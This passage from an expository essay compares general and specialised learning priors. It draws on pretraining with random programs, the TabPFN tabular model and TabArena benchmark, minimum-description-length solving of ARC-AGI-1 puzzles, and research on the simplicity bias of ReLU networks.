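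Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, extended the approach to real data, including natural language and code. He passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, which turns noise into partly predictable text, and trained a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer beat chance on all six test datasets, and larger versions did better. It beat a Markov model, a simple predictor that uses at most the last five characters and learns their statistics as it goes, in only some cases. When trained further on real data, it learned faster and generalised better than a transformer trained from scratch. Bloem presents the method as a way to use computation in place of data.

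Random programs are an inefficient source of lessons, because most of them produce output that is either trivial or unlearnable. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained a second network to write the programs. They first thought of rewarding it for output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can always make its output harder by adding random bytes. Instead, they rewarded programs whose output would push the learner's weights along the direction in which they had recently been moving. The learner never trained on natural data, yet its loss on text, code, images, speech and melodies fell predictably as computation increased. They fitted the loss with the formula

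loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and E, A and α are fitted separately for each dataset. The exponent α was comparable to that of networks trained directly on natural data. A learner that received programs from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly. A third learner trained on artificial grammars did well on language-like data but less consistently on other kinds.

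This is the best evidence so far that structure from no particular field helps in many fields, but it has two limits. The exponent describes how quickly the loss falls, not how low it gets, and a network that hasn't been trained on English must still learn the vocabulary. The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on web text and DNA, so a little information about natural data influenced the training.

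Artificial data may be most useful as a supplement to natural data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) cites two experiments. In one, a language model trained first on formal languages needed 33 percent fewer tokens of text to reach the same loss. In the other, models trained first on procedurally generated data needed only 55 to 86 percent of the original data. In both experiments, general structure replaced some of the specialised data.

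The choice of programming language may matter more for these networks than for an exact Solomonoff predictor. If a c-bit program can translate between two machines, switching machines raises the exact predictor's total loss by at most c bits. Li and Teng show that when a network trains on one machine's programs but faces tasks weighted by another's, its approximation error can count up to about 4^c times as much, which is about a million times for a c of 10 bits. This is a worst-case bound for approximations of a given quality, so actual networks may do much better.

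### Prediction from tables

Tables are the best place to compare general and specialised rules, because hospitals, banks and laboratories keep their records in them and statisticians have spent decades refining methods for them. Practitioners usually favour *gradient boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tune its settings separately for each dataset.

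TabPFN takes the opposite approach. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*. They trained one network on millions of artificial tables, made roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random causal structure that determines which variables influence which, with a preference for simple structures.
2. Draw random functions and noise to connect the variables, and generate rows of data.
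3. Choose one column as the target and hide some of its values.
4. Train the network to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table.

The network takes a real table and the new rows as input and returns predictions for those rows in a single pass, without changing its weights. In effect, it has learned to approximate a mixture over simple causal models, and it adapts to a table much as context-tree weighting adapts to a string.

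Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN beat all previous methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours, about 5,100 times as long. The 2.8 seconds exclude pretraining time, which a fair comparison has to spread over all later uses. If pretraining took two weeks on comparable hardware, the time saved would equal the pretraining time after 84 datasets that would otherwise have needed four hours each.

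The restriction to small tables makes sense in theory because the extra loss from learning, (k/2) × log₂ n, becomes a smaller share of the total loss as the number of rows grows, so a good prior can reduce the total by proportionally less. The restriction also makes practical sense because the network has to process the whole table each time it makes forecasts.

The strongest check on such claims is *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new methods. They selected 51 of 1,053 datasets and did about 25 million runs with 16 models. They found that networks pretrained for small data, along with some networks trained separately on each dataset, matched or beat gradient boosting. The benchmark isn't completely independent, since its team overlaps with TabPFN's, but its code is public.

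By May 2026, the benchmark covered seven pretrained models, including the *Nature* version of TabPFN and a successor, TabPFN-2.6, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). All methods use the same split into training and test rows. The curators removed datasets with duplicate rows, wrong labels or columns that leaked information about the target, since a flexible model can exploit such leaks and look better than it is.

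*TabArena* covers small and medium-sized tables whose rows are independent draws from one source. It leaves out very small tables, large tables, and tables whose source changes over time, such as a bank's records during a financial crisis. These are difficult for any rule that learned its prior from artificial tables in which the same process generated every row, though they are hard for tuned methods too.

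TabPFN is somewhere between a universal predictor and a local rule in how general it is. Bloem reports a common argument that networks of this type need a carefully tuned prior that overlaps with the data they are applied to. TabPFN's designers based its prior on causal structures because they thought real tables come from such structures. That choice relies on knowledge about tables in general rather than about a field such as medicine or banking.

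Its rivals aren't local in Norton's sense either. Gradient boosting is a general method, and a program can tune it to a table of patient data without any medical knowledge. The comparison shows that one broad prior can replace tuning on many small tables, but not that it can replace a doctor who knows which measurements are reliable and which combinations of them are meaningful.

### Description length alone on ARC-AGI-1

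ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles designed by Chollet, whose denial that general intelligence exists prompted Yudkowsky's ranking of predictors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With so few examples, success depends heavily on the solver's inductive bias.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) applies minimum description length directly. Its network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains separately on each puzzle, with the answer removed, by searching for the puzzle's shortest description. It solves 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles without using the benchmark's training puzzles. Ordinary deep learning would normally fail completely with so little data, so this is impressive evidence that a preference for short descriptions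 can supply much of the inductive bias needed. However, some of that bias may come from the network's design, since a designer can build in knowledge about grids without pretraining.

Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic with vast prior knowledge, scored 97.5 percent on the same benchmark in July 2026, as the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5*. The description-length method solved one puzzle in five without any prior knowledge. This is not a controlled comparison, because the systems differ in size, training data and computation.

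Generalists and localists can both cite this result. Claude Opus 5 easily outperformed CompressARC and does far more kinds of work, which supports the generalist view. But people designed the puzzles, and a model trained on much of what people write has a prior well suited to puzzles that people find natural. A localist could therefore call it a specialist in human concerns, though a generalist could answer that the same method would have learned from any other large body of structured data.

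### When simplicity is the wrong bias

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that the bias of ReLU networks towards simple functions "is not universally useful". ReLU is a common *activation function*, the fixed operation that each unit of a network applies to its input. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Building on other researchers' findings that the bias stems from ReLU, they had a program search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification, it found functions almost identical to ReLU and to a smoother variant of it, so the standard bias was close to ideal. For several other tasks, it found functions that biased the network towards more complex solutions, which predicted better. Image tasks shaped much of modern network design, so researchers may have wrongly assumed that a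 bias suited to images suits every task.

This is good evidence against treating standard networks as universal learners, but it doesn't refute a preference for short programs. A function can be complex for a network and still have a very short description. For example, the rule "answer 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1" fits in a line of code, yet changing any single input reverses the answer. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* measures simplicity by frequency (roughly, how rapidly the output varies with the input), and by that standard the odd-number rule is about as complex as a function can be. Teney and colleagues say that "complexity" is too crude a term to describe how one bias differs from another.

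Their remedy is also a general procedure, because the program chose the activation function from the data. Learning the choice from data works reliably only with many examples, as it does when choosing between take-the-best and regression. When examples are few, someone who already knows the right bias for the field has an advantage.

Specialised models remain hard to beat where experts have precise knowledge that would take a lot of data or computation to learn. Protein structure is the usual example, and Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold to make this point. AlphaFold's success came partly from general learning, since it trained a neural network on known protein structures, but its designers built that network around facts about proteins. Specialised rules also need less computing power. PNG runs on a cheap phone that couldn't run a model with 70 billion parameters.

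### Results that would change the verdict

On present evidence, one broad prior can match models tuned separately to each of many small tables, and a large model trained on text can compress images and audio better than ordinary formats do. Both methods incorporate substantial knowledge of their environments. Networks trained on random programs come closest to doing without such knowledge, but so far they have outperformed only weak baselines.

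Stronger evidence for general rules would require a network that trains on no natural data, has all its settings fixed before anyone looks at the tests, and matches good specialists in several unrelated fields. Li and Teng's theorem suggests that these should include unusual fields, where a model with excellent average performance is most likely to fail.

To support the localist, experts would have to beat the best general rules by a wide margin on new datasets from many fields, even with tens of thousands of examples. The general rule would then need to be retested with the experts' variables, because experts often contribute variables as well as rules, as when a doctor replaces height and weight with a ratio. If the general rule caught up, the experts' advantage would lie in their choice of variables. If it stayed behind despite plenty of data, Norton's claim that good inference depends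 on local facts would have much better support than it does now.
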